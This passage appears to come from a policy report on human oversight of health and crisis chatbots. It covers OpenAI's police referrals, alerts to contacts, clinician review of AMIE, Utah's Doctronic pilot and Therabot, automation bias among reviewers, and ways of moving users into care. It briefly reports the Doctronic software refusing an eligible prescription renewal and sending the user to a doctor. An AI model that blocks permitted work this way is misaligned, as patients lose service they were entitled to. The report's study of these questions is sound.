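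OpenAI had also changed its criteria several months before the letter. O'Leary doesn't mention the company re-examining accounts banned under the old criteria. If it had done so as soon as the criteria changed, it might have referred this account before the attack. Any developer that lowers its threshold should review its recent borderline cases, which are few enough for people to reread.

The ban had little effect because the shooter used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police published her name. Banning a potentially dangerous user without telling anyone may be worse than doing nothing, because the company can no longer monitor the person and nobody else starts to.

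Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it "looks like" OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent them, according to 620 CKRM. The police would have had eight months' notice, but they might not have been able to do much about a teenager who had written violent scenarios.

### What OpenAI and Canada did next

O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems. The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce new rules. AI chatbot companies would have a duty to act responsibly and need crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’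 but safety advocates say more work* (2026).

The online safety bill doesn't require companies to report violent content to the police, although British Columbia had asked for that (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities.

A law requiring AI companies to report threats would be hard to write. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She thinks a law would have to be narrow enough to protect users' privacy but still require companies to tell the police about serious threats. A company facing fines for missed cases would have a strong incentive to report too much, and the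 police would then have to find the serious threats among thousands of reports about harmless users, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about 15 a week from a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it hasn't said how many led to charges or turned out to be mistaken. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The most useful figure the reports could include is the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat.

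A referral can have serious consequences for the user. In one case OpenAI cites, a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

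The table compares OpenAI's alerts.

| | Trusted contact | Parent | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The user, with the contact's agreement | The parent, by linking accounts | OpenAI, for all users |
| Trigger | A serious safety concern about suicide | Possible signs of acute distress | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Who reviews it | A small, specially trained team | Trained reviewers | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases |
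| What the recipient learns | That suicide came up in a worrying way | What they need to support the teenager's safety | In the Brazilian case, the user's messages but not the replies, according to his lawyer |

### Unsafe relatives, police visits and silence

An alert may reach someone who makes matters worse. Adults can protect themselves by choosing a contact they trust, though a controlling partner might insist on being chosen. Teenagers can't choose, and the parent who gets the alert may be causing the distress through violence or contempt. It helps to withhold the transcript so that the parent can't read what the teenager wrote about them, but the parent still learns that the teenager has been talking to the chatbot.

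This objection is a better reason to change parental alerts than to abolish them, because most parents would want to help. OpenAI could let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Its reviewers already read flagged conversations in context, so they could also withhold an alert when a teenager describes violence at home and have the chatbot offer a child-protection helpline.

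Another objection is that police officers who check on a suicidal person can frighten or injure them. OpenAI's stated policy avoids most of this risk by reserving police referrals for threats to others. But the notice to a trusted contact suggests calling the emergency services, and a friend who lives far away and can't reach the person may well call. In places where a mental health team can respond without the police, the notice should give that team's number first.

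The argument is different when a user threatens someone else, because the possible victims haven't agreed to bear the risk. A police referral can then be justified even if it does the user some harm. A friend can help after seeing very little of a conversation, but OpenAI should give the police both sides of it, since a user's message can look much worse without the reply that prompted it.

People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they think somebody is listening. Elliot Taylor of ThroughLine told Reuters that people in distress tend to share things online that they would be too embarrassed to tell a person. A 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that stricter moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram. Those sympathisers had more to fear from the police than most users in distress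 do, so alerting a friend could have a much smaller effect.

In Koko's trial, which is a closer parallel, one of the main reasons people gave for avoiding crisis services was that they didn't want the police called. If that worry keeps people from services they would have to contact themselves, some will surely hold back from a chatbot whose operator can contact the police without asking them.

An opt-in alert to a friend should deter far fewer people than police referral, because people who dislike the idea can leave it off. But users may confuse the two and assume that ChatGPT reports everything. OpenAI could reduce that confusion by stating in the chat, when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, who might see what they write and who won't.

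The company could also measure the deterrent effect by inviting a random half of its users to name a contact, then comparing how often the two groups mention suicidal thoughts over the following weeks. If the invited group mentioned them noticeably less often, some of its members would probably be keeping quiet, since an invitation alone is unlikely to make people much less suicidal. The company could then ask users whose contact received an alert whether that person got in touch and whether it helped.

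## Having clinicians review what the chatbot says

OpenAI's reviewers can alert a friend or the police, but only after the user has read what ChatGPT wrote. A clinician who reviews the conversation can also correct the advice. How much harm this prevents depends largely on when the review happens. The clinician can approve the advice before the user sees it, watch the conversation and take over if it goes wrong, or read the transcript afterwards.

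### Approval before the user sees the advice

AMIE is Google's experimental chatbot for taking medical histories and suggesting diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a "guardrailed" version that leaves all individual medical advice to a doctor:

1. AMIE interviews the patient by text. Another model checks each reply before it goes out and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation.
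2. AMIE summarises what the patient has told it, asks for corrections and explains that a doctor will see the transcript.
3. The software writes a medical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads the transcript, the note and the draft, and edits them if necessary. The doctor then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The doctor is responsible for the final decision. The patient gets no advice until a doctor reaches the case, so the delay depends on how many cases are waiting.

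Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times: once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to avoid giving advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and independent doctors graded the results.

| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
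|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Graders approved of the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The clinicians compared with AMIE had no training in the test's unusual format, which required them to interview someone by text and then withhold an opinion. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably underestimates the clinicians, so these results don't show that AMIE is a better clinician than they are.

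The results for the reviewing doctors are more useful. Reviewing an AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but they still spent more than half as long on each patient.

The doctors' edits improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Their edits to the early-career doctors' drafts improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. Some of the apparent decline may come from the doctors shortening AMIE's long notes, which the graders might have preferred in full. The doctors did consistently correct facts that AMIE had made up, and they often added tests or recommended more urgent care. Their review therefore seems more valuable for catching an occasional dangerous mistake than for improving a typical diagnosis.

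### How Utah plans to relax approval

Utah is testing whether an AI can perform well enough to renew prescriptions without a clinician's approval. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a health technology company, handles renewals. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

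At the start of the pilot, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before Doctronic's software can handle that class alone. After that, the software sends refills straight to the pharmacy unless it is uncertain or finds a warning sign, such as a possible drug interaction. Medical Economics (2026) reports that it passes those cases to a clinician, and that patients whose requests it doesn't clear can have a free video visit. Doctronic also plans to check a random 10% of the later renewals, according to Fortune (2026).

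When a reporter in Salt Lake City tried to renew a prescription, the software refused and transferred the reporter to a video chat with a doctor, even though the prescription was normally eligible, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

Reviewing 250 cases is enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If the software makes a given error at rate *p*, the chance that the error never appears in 250 cases is:

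(1 − *p*)^250

A review of 250 cases has an 8% chance of missing an error that occurs in one case out of 100. The chance rises to 78% for an error that occurs in one case out of 1,000, so the software would probably pass the review despite such an error. The later 10% sample would eventually reveal the error but miss about nine out of ten instances. Doctronic says its software matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. At that rate, physicians would disagree with it about twice in 250 cases, but the figure doesn't show who was right or how much the disagreement mattered.

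About three months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company rated disagreements between its software and clinicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. These results support continuing the pilot, but they can't show that autonomous renewal is safe, because clinicians reviewed every decision.

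Responsibility for the prescriptions shifts as clinicians stop reviewing them. In the first phase, a practitioner authorises each renewal, but once the software works alone, no clinician has approved the prescription. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, which it says holds the software to the same legal standards as a doctor. Utah has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract.

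### Taking over a live conversation

Clinician approval works for prescriptions, which patients can usually wait for, but it works badly in conversation because someone describing a panic attack can't wait an hour for each reply. In a live takeover design, the chatbot answers immediately while a clinician follows along and can take over.

Alan, a French health insurer, added a chatbot called Mo to its medical advice service in 2024. Patients could choose Mo or wait for a doctor. Doctors were responsible for Mo's advice. A doctor had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and could stop Mo at any point. If a message was bad enough, the doctor could hide it, which meant taking over the conversation. After every chat, the doctor read the whole exchange and checked in with the patient.

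In *Conversational Medical AI*, Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) tested this in a three-week randomised experiment with 926 conversations. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than the control group (4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42), though patients rated only a fifth of conversations. Doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid three. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of the 298 completed conversations. Alan funded the study and employed most of the researchers.

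If a doctor used the full 15 minutes, a typical conversation would be over before the first rating arrived. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, so one exchange took about 1.3 minutes, and Mo sent only about four messages per conversation. The doctor's check-in at the end may therefore have protected patients more than the ability to interrupt did.

A clinic in Boston used much closer supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients talk to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could discuss possible diagnoses with them. A doctor watched each chat from start to finish over a video call, with instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

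- someone was in immediate danger
- the AI was causing the patient significant distress
- the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

The doctors never had to stop a chat. In three cases they clarified or corrected something, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

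The result is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 a day in a service with 10,000 daily chats. The study had no comparison group, and Google helped to run it. Having a doctor watch every chat also doesn't save doctors' time, because the patient then sees another doctor.

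Neither study covers the people who most need someone to step in. Alan kept Mo out of conversations with signs of mental distress, and the Boston clinic excluded mental health complaints. One Boston patient had booked an appointment for something else and turned out, during the chat, to want to discuss a mental health problem. A live takeover service for suicidal users would need clinicians who could respond within a minute or two at any hour, or a way to transfer the user to a service that already has such clinicians.

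### Reading the conversation afterwards

In the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot, the chatbot's messages were reviewed after it had sent them. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports the results for Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained on expert-written dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the chatbot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

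The table shows the average fall in each symptom score. The four-week depression figures come from Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The others come from a Medscape article reposted in Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025).

| | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
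|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (scale of 0 to 27) | 6.13 | 2.63 | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety | 2.32 | 0.13 | 3.18 | 1.11 |
| Eating disorder symptoms | 9.83 | 1.66 | 10.23 | 3.70 |

Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after they were sent and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, such as when it gave medical advice.

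So the trial tested a supervised chatbot. No group used Therabot unsupervised, so the results don't show whether the staff prevented any harm, such as a suicide attempt. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Medscape that people may be tempted to conclude that patients can simply be handed over to chatbots, "but that is not what happened".

Supervision probably doesn't explain the average improvement, though. A difference of 3.5 points on the depression scale across 106 people adds up to 371 points, so each of the 28 interventions would have had to lower someone's score by about 13 points, almost half the scale. The daily conversations are a more likely cause, along with the disappointment of being put on a waiting list, which may have made the other group do worse. Supervision matters for rare and serious harm, which hardly affects an average symptom score and which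 a trial of 106 users is far too small to measure.

When clinicians review replies after they are sent, the user gets each reply at once and may act on it before a clinician can read and correct it. Because no clinician approved the advice, responsibility for an error would presumably lie mainly with the operator, although a clinician who read a dangerous reply and did nothing would share that responsibility.

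Such close reading is unusual. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of 21 chatbots and found that human oversight during use was limited and that few of the studies systematically tracked harm.

### How many reviewers a service needs

Staffing is a likely reason for not having clinicians read every conversation. If a service has 10,000 conversations a day and each takes five minutes to read, reading them all takes 833 hours. If reviewers spend seven hours a day reading, the service needs about 119 of them on duty. Covering weekends with people who work five days a week raises that to about 167, before holidays and sick leave. If software flags 2% of the conversations and people read only those 200, the reading takes under 17 hours, the daily work of between two and three reviewers.

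The table extends the calculation to the other arrangements, on the assumption that a conversation lasts 20 minutes and approval takes 60% as long, which is roughly what it took in the guardrailed AMIE study.

| Arrangement | Conversations a day per arrangement | Minutes each | Reviewers on duty | When a clinician can correct a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician watches each conversation | 10,000 | 20 | 476 | Within moments |
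| A clinician approves all advice | 10,000 | 12 | 286 | Before the user sees it |
| A clinician reads everything afterwards | 10,000 | 5 | 119 | When someone reads it |
| A clinician reads a flagged 8% | 800 | 5 | 10 | When someone reads it, if the software flags it |
| A clinician reads a flagged 2% | 200 | 5 | 2.4 | When someone reads it, if the software flags it |

A small trial suggests that flagging can keep clinicians' workload manageable. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed all the alerts, and none was serious enough to need a phone call. But the trial had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so an ordinary service would probably have more alerts and more urgent ones.

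Flagging saves so much labour that any large service will end up relying on it, but reviewers then miss every problem the software doesn't flag. A detector that scans the user's messages for distress will miss a calm user receiving wrong advice about stopping an antidepressant. The service needs a separate check on the chatbot's replies, and it should also have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations. One reviewer can read 84 a day. Reading this sample won't protect many users directly, but it will show how much the flagging misses.

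### Why reviewers miss errors

A clinician who reads a conversation may still miss what is wrong with it. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

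That is a good result for an adviser, but a reviewer has to catch the AI's errors. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Seeing its answer reduced the number of those cases that the doctors got right from 48 to 31, so they correctly overruled it only about a third of the time. Judging a chatbot's conversation is a different task from answering a dermatology question, so the rate may not be the same. But a service shouldn't assume that its reviewers catch most errors.

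Doctors who had been right gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the sources may not explain the whole difference, because a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously.

Pathologists had the same trouble in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38, so about 7% of all assessments went from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't change that rate, but it made the pathologists' estimates less accurate. Giving reviewers more time might therefore improve their accuracy without making them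 much less likely to follow bad advice.

Researchers have tested other remedies, with disappointing results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's is more promising, but the dermatology doctors did that and still abandoned many correct answers.

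*AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. Both approaches did better than conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. A clinician's approval may therefore add less accuracy than people expect, especially as models improve. It still gives the patient someone who is accountable and who may have information that the model lacks.

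Better models could also make review harder, because it is hard to stay suspicious when errors are rare. A reviewer who reads 84 conversations a day, with one serious error in every 1,000, will see such an error about once every 12 working days. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to. An operator could mix conversations with known errors into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. This might also keep the reviewers alert.

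Some clinicians don't read the material. In the Boston study, doctors were supposed to receive the transcript and summary of each patient's chat with AMIE before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to review them. The research team had to email the transcripts because the system wasn't connected to the clinic's records. A law that requires a licensed professional to review a chatbot's advice achieves little if the professional receives it after the appointment.

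Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the chatbot passes on. In one guardrailed AMIE case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor could find that mistake by checking the transcript, but the transcript won't include a symptom the chatbot never asked about. AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, more than either human group. No good clinician asks about everything, but the reviewer still won't have answers to the questions AMIE didn't ask.

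The Utah pilot faces a similar problem, because a patient may forget a drug or a diagnosis that appears in a doctor's files. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. With a mental health chatbot, the missing fact might be an earlier suicide attempt. Reviewers should be able to see the relevant records, with the user's consent, and to ask the user questions before approving anything. The doctors who reviewed AMIE's cases complained that the system gave them too little opportunity to contact the patient directly.

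## Moving the user into human care

A clinician who reviews a chatbot's conversations can correct its advice, but some users need to see a clinician in person or remotely. If the chatbot only advises them to see a doctor, they have to arrange the visit themselves. The other ways of moving users into care leave them less to arrange, and users tend to drop out at a different point in each.

| Route | What the user still has to do | Where people tend to drop out |
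|---|---|---|
| Advice to see a doctor | Find a service, book and attend | Between reading the advice and acting on it |
| Booking link | Click, choose a time and attend | Before they reach the link |
| Chatbot that completes the intake form | Answer its questions, wait and attend | On the waiting list |
| Call from a person | Answer the phone, then attend | When the phone rings |
| Warm handoff | Stay until the next helper joins, then attend | When no helper is free, or before the next appointment |

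### Advice to see a doctor

Advice is useful only if it is right and the user can recognise it as right. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The 1,298 UK participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to see a GP or call an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

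The models did much better alone than with people, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026).

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that they named the condition less often than people who used a search engine, who named it more than 40% of the time.

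Users were about 60 percentage points less accurate than the models at naming the condition, but only about 12 points less accurate at choosing what to do. The models themselves were wrong about what to do in 44% of cases. Better communication between users and models would therefore have helped people understand what was wrong with them much more than it would have helped them decide where to go.

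The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the losses. Users often didn't know what information the model needed, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart. In two conversations about the same kind of brain bleed, a participant who described "the worst headache ever" was correctly told that they needed immediate care. Another wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

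These were models from late 2024, and newer ones would probably choose the right course of action more often. But even a model with perfect medical knowledge can't use a symptom that the user leaves out, unless it asks. The participants were also acting out written scenarios. People with a real headache know more about it than a scenario contains, though they may be too frightened or unwell to describe it clearly.

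Older symptom checkers ask a fixed series of questions, so users don't have to guess what matters. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a randomised trial by Kopka and colleagues, one of these checkers raised the share of people who judged urgency correctly from 53.2% to 64.5%. Its users revised their view of the urgency more often than people using a general-purpose language model (27% compared with 17%). A chatbot could likewise ask about a few warning signs before it suggests where to go.

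### How many people follow the advice

People often don't follow advice, even when it is good. In *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*, Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven (2023) found few studies of whether people follow a digital triage tool's advice. In those studies, between 57% and 67.5% of people did. The higher figure comes from the website of NHS 111, the British service for urgent medical advice. Among people who telephoned NHS 111, 88% followed the advice. Callers may differ from website users in age or in how worried they are, so speaking to a person may not explain the whole 20-point gap.

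Results also depend on how researchers measure compliance. In the experiment reported in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, 77.7% of participants followed a decision aid. The rate was lower when real patients had to go to a hospital. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* reports that 14 of 26 people went to an emergency department when a symptom checker advised it. The sample was very small, but Pairon and colleagues' review also found that people often judge emergency advice to be unnecessary. They are sometimes right, because designers make these tools cautious.

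People who dislike the advice from a symptom questionnaire may take it again. Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein, a private hospital in São Paulo, Brazil, has patients answer a short questionnaire in its app before a video consultation. Each run ends with either a place in the video queue or advice to go to an emergency department. Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App*, analysed 194,976 runs by 62,006 people, including one person who went through the questionnaire 63 times in a single session. People started again 66% of the time after being advised to go to an emergency department, compared with 9% of the time after being offered a video visit.

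People probably wanted a video visit and kept trying until they got one. This can't be confirmed from the logs, since some may have chosen the wrong complaint at first. But over 90% of users never went back to change an answer. They started again instead, often under a different complaint. The doctors on the video calls sent 13.7% of their patients to an emergency department, so the questionnaire had probably been too cautious with many people but right about some of those who bypassed it.

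A user can get round a chatbot's advice even more easily, just by describing the pain more mildly. If someone mentions a sudden, severe headache and later calls it "just a bad headache", the chatbot should ask what changed before it gives less urgent advice. It can't do this if the user starts a new conversation, unless it can remember earlier ones.

Chatbots have also largely stopped giving the mildest form of this advice, a warning that they are not doctors. *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma et al., 2025) found such disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025. The decline may make users trust the answers more than they should. It probably has little effect on whether they reach a doctor, because a stock warning doesn't help anyone find one or book an appointment. Chatbots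 have not stopped referring people in a crisis, however, as the audit by Nepal and colleagues showed.

### Putting a booking link beside the advice

CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, built a symptom checker from the company Ada Health into its app and linked it to its own clinics. Cotte and colleagues, some of whom work for Ada, followed patients through it between November 2023 and October 2024:

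1. The patient said what kind of care they were planning to seek.
2. They answered questions about their symptoms and read a report with likely conditions and a recommendation.
3. They said again what they planned to do.
4. A button marked "What's next?" then led to services they could book, such as a video consultation.

Of the 16,159 people who finished the assessment, only 4,812 (30%) went on to the second question about their plans, which came before the booking options. The questions added for the study may have caused some of this drop-off. People who only wanted to know what was wrong would also have had no reason to continue. Still, a developer who wants people to book should put the link next to the recommendation, because some people will leave at every extra screen.

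The researchers were able to find out what 721 people did next from medical records or an email survey. Among those whose original plan was also known, only 41% had followed it. Visits to a primary care doctor made up 16.3% of plans but 42.1% of actual care, while specialist visits made up 49.7% of plans and about 30% of actual care.

Doctors who didn't know what the software had recommended then judged whether each non-emergency patient had chosen the right level of care. They approved of about 30% of the original plans, 35% of the plans people made after reading the report, and 64% of the care people received. Most of the improvement came after people read the report, when they saw what they could book. The offer of a same-day appointment with a primary care doctor may have persuaded people more than a written explanation of why they didn't need a specialist.

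That interpretation is plausible but unproven. The researchers didn't record which links people clicked, and the study had no control group. Some patients would have changed their plans anyway as their symptoms got better or worse. Patients also had to share their report with CUF to take part, and this requirement selected for people who already wanted care.

The link moved some people to cheaper care and others to emergency care. Emergency visits made up 13.4% of people's plans but 21.2% of the care they actually got. Doctors judged 95 of the emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those were by people who hadn't originally planned one. Of the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. Doctors reviewed 29 of those cases and thought 27 had been right not to go. The other two, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected wrist fracture,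 had ignored the software's advice to seek emergency care.

Even after reading the report, only 45% of people did what they had just said they would do. A developer that asks users whether they intend to see a doctor will learn little about whether they go.

### A chatbot that fills in the referral

*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) describes Limbic Access, a chatbot for NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression. The chatbot appears on local services' websites, where it checks whether a visitor's age and address make them eligible and collects the details needed for a referral. It then asks whether they will also answer questions about their symptoms, and about 97% agree. The answers go into the patient's record for the clinician to read before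 the assessment. Some services also let people book the assessment directly.

*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* describes a chatbot that points users to emergency services and sends the clinic a crisis alert if they indicate an acute risk, such as suicidal intent. This combines a cold referral with human escalation.

In 2024 Johanna Habicht and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of whether the chatbot brings in more patients. They compared 14 services that had adopted it with 14 similar services that used an ordinary web form, covering 129,400 patients in all. They matched the services on their number of referrals, recovery rates and waiting times, then compared the three months before the launch with the three months after. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* reports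 these changes:

| Change in referrals | Services with the chatbot | Services with a web form |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | +15% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British patients | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British patients | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary patients | +179% | −5% |

The larger increases among minority groups are the most interesting result, because these groups have often had worse access to therapy. One possible reason is that people who expect a stranger to judge them find it easier to start with software. Non-binary patients mentioned the absence of a human in their feedback more often than men and women did, while Asian and Black patients more often wrote that the process made them realise they needed treatment. But these comments averaged only 51 characters, and Sin (2024) points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* that the web form didn't involve a human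 either. The chatbot's encouragement may have mattered more, by helping people keep going through a long list of questions about painful subjects.

The comparison also can't show that the chatbot caused the increase. The services chose whether to adopt it, and a service that buys a new chatbot may also redesign its website or advertise to groups it hasn't been reaching. Matching services on past referrals doesn't remove that problem. Three months is short enough that the chatbot's novelty could have affected the results, and the 179% rise among non-binary patients probably started from a small number. The study's six authors were also on the team behind Rollwage and colleagues' paper, and some members of that team developed and sell the product.

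Habicht and colleagues ran a randomised experiment alongside the main study. Participants rated the chatbot as a better experience than either a web form or a similar chatbot without AI. But they were only imagining that they needed therapy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot would lead more people to refer themselves.

A referral doesn't always lead to treatment. In 2021–22, 31% of people referred to Talking Therapies left the waiting list before treatment began, as Rollwage and colleagues note. Suppose the chatbot caused the whole difference between the two groups of services, which was nine extra referrals for every 100 before. If 31% of those nine also dropped out, about six more people would start treatment. But Sin warns that the chatbot might merely move the bottleneck. If the service had no spare therapists, the number starting treatment wouldn't rise, and everyone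 would wait longer.

Waiting times hadn't risen noticeably by the end of the three months, and the services carried out no fewer clinical assessments. Results were better in the earlier study of 64,862 patients across nine services, where people who came through the chatbot waited less, dropped out less and recovered more often than those who came by other routes. This comparison is weaker than the one between services, because people who choose to type to a chatbot may differ from those whose GP refers them. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for symptom severity but had no demographic details for patients who came by other routes.

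The direct booking feature may matter most, because it gives people an appointment date before they leave the page. The clinical questions can also help if patients then don't have to repeat everything at the assessment.

### A call from a person

Spring Health, an American company that provides mental health care through employers, follows up when someone's answers to a questionnaire suggest suicidal thoughts. The person sees a crisis number to click on. A licensed clinician also phones them, leaves a voicemail if they don't pick up, and sends an email.

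The company responds more urgently when someone reports a plan, an intention or recent suicidal behaviour. It tells the person that a clinician will call within two hours and that it may send emergency services if nobody can reach them. If the first call fails, the clinician calls again within 50 minutes, then tries the person's emergency contact. If that also fails, the company may ask for a welfare check.

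Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2025), in *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings*, followed 6,131 people for six months after a screening found them at risk of suicide. None had received treatment in the six months before the screening. Within 24 hours, clinicians reached 71% of those at immediate risk and 39% of the others, or 49% overall.

| | Reached within 24 hours | Not reached |
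|---|---|---|
| Had at least three appointments within 90 days | 71.2% | 59.4% |
| Reported suicidal thoughts again within six months | 17.0% | 22.6% |

The figures in the table are estimates from statistical models that adjust for age, gender, level of risk and how much people expected treatment to help. People the clinicians reached also had their first appointment about a week sooner.

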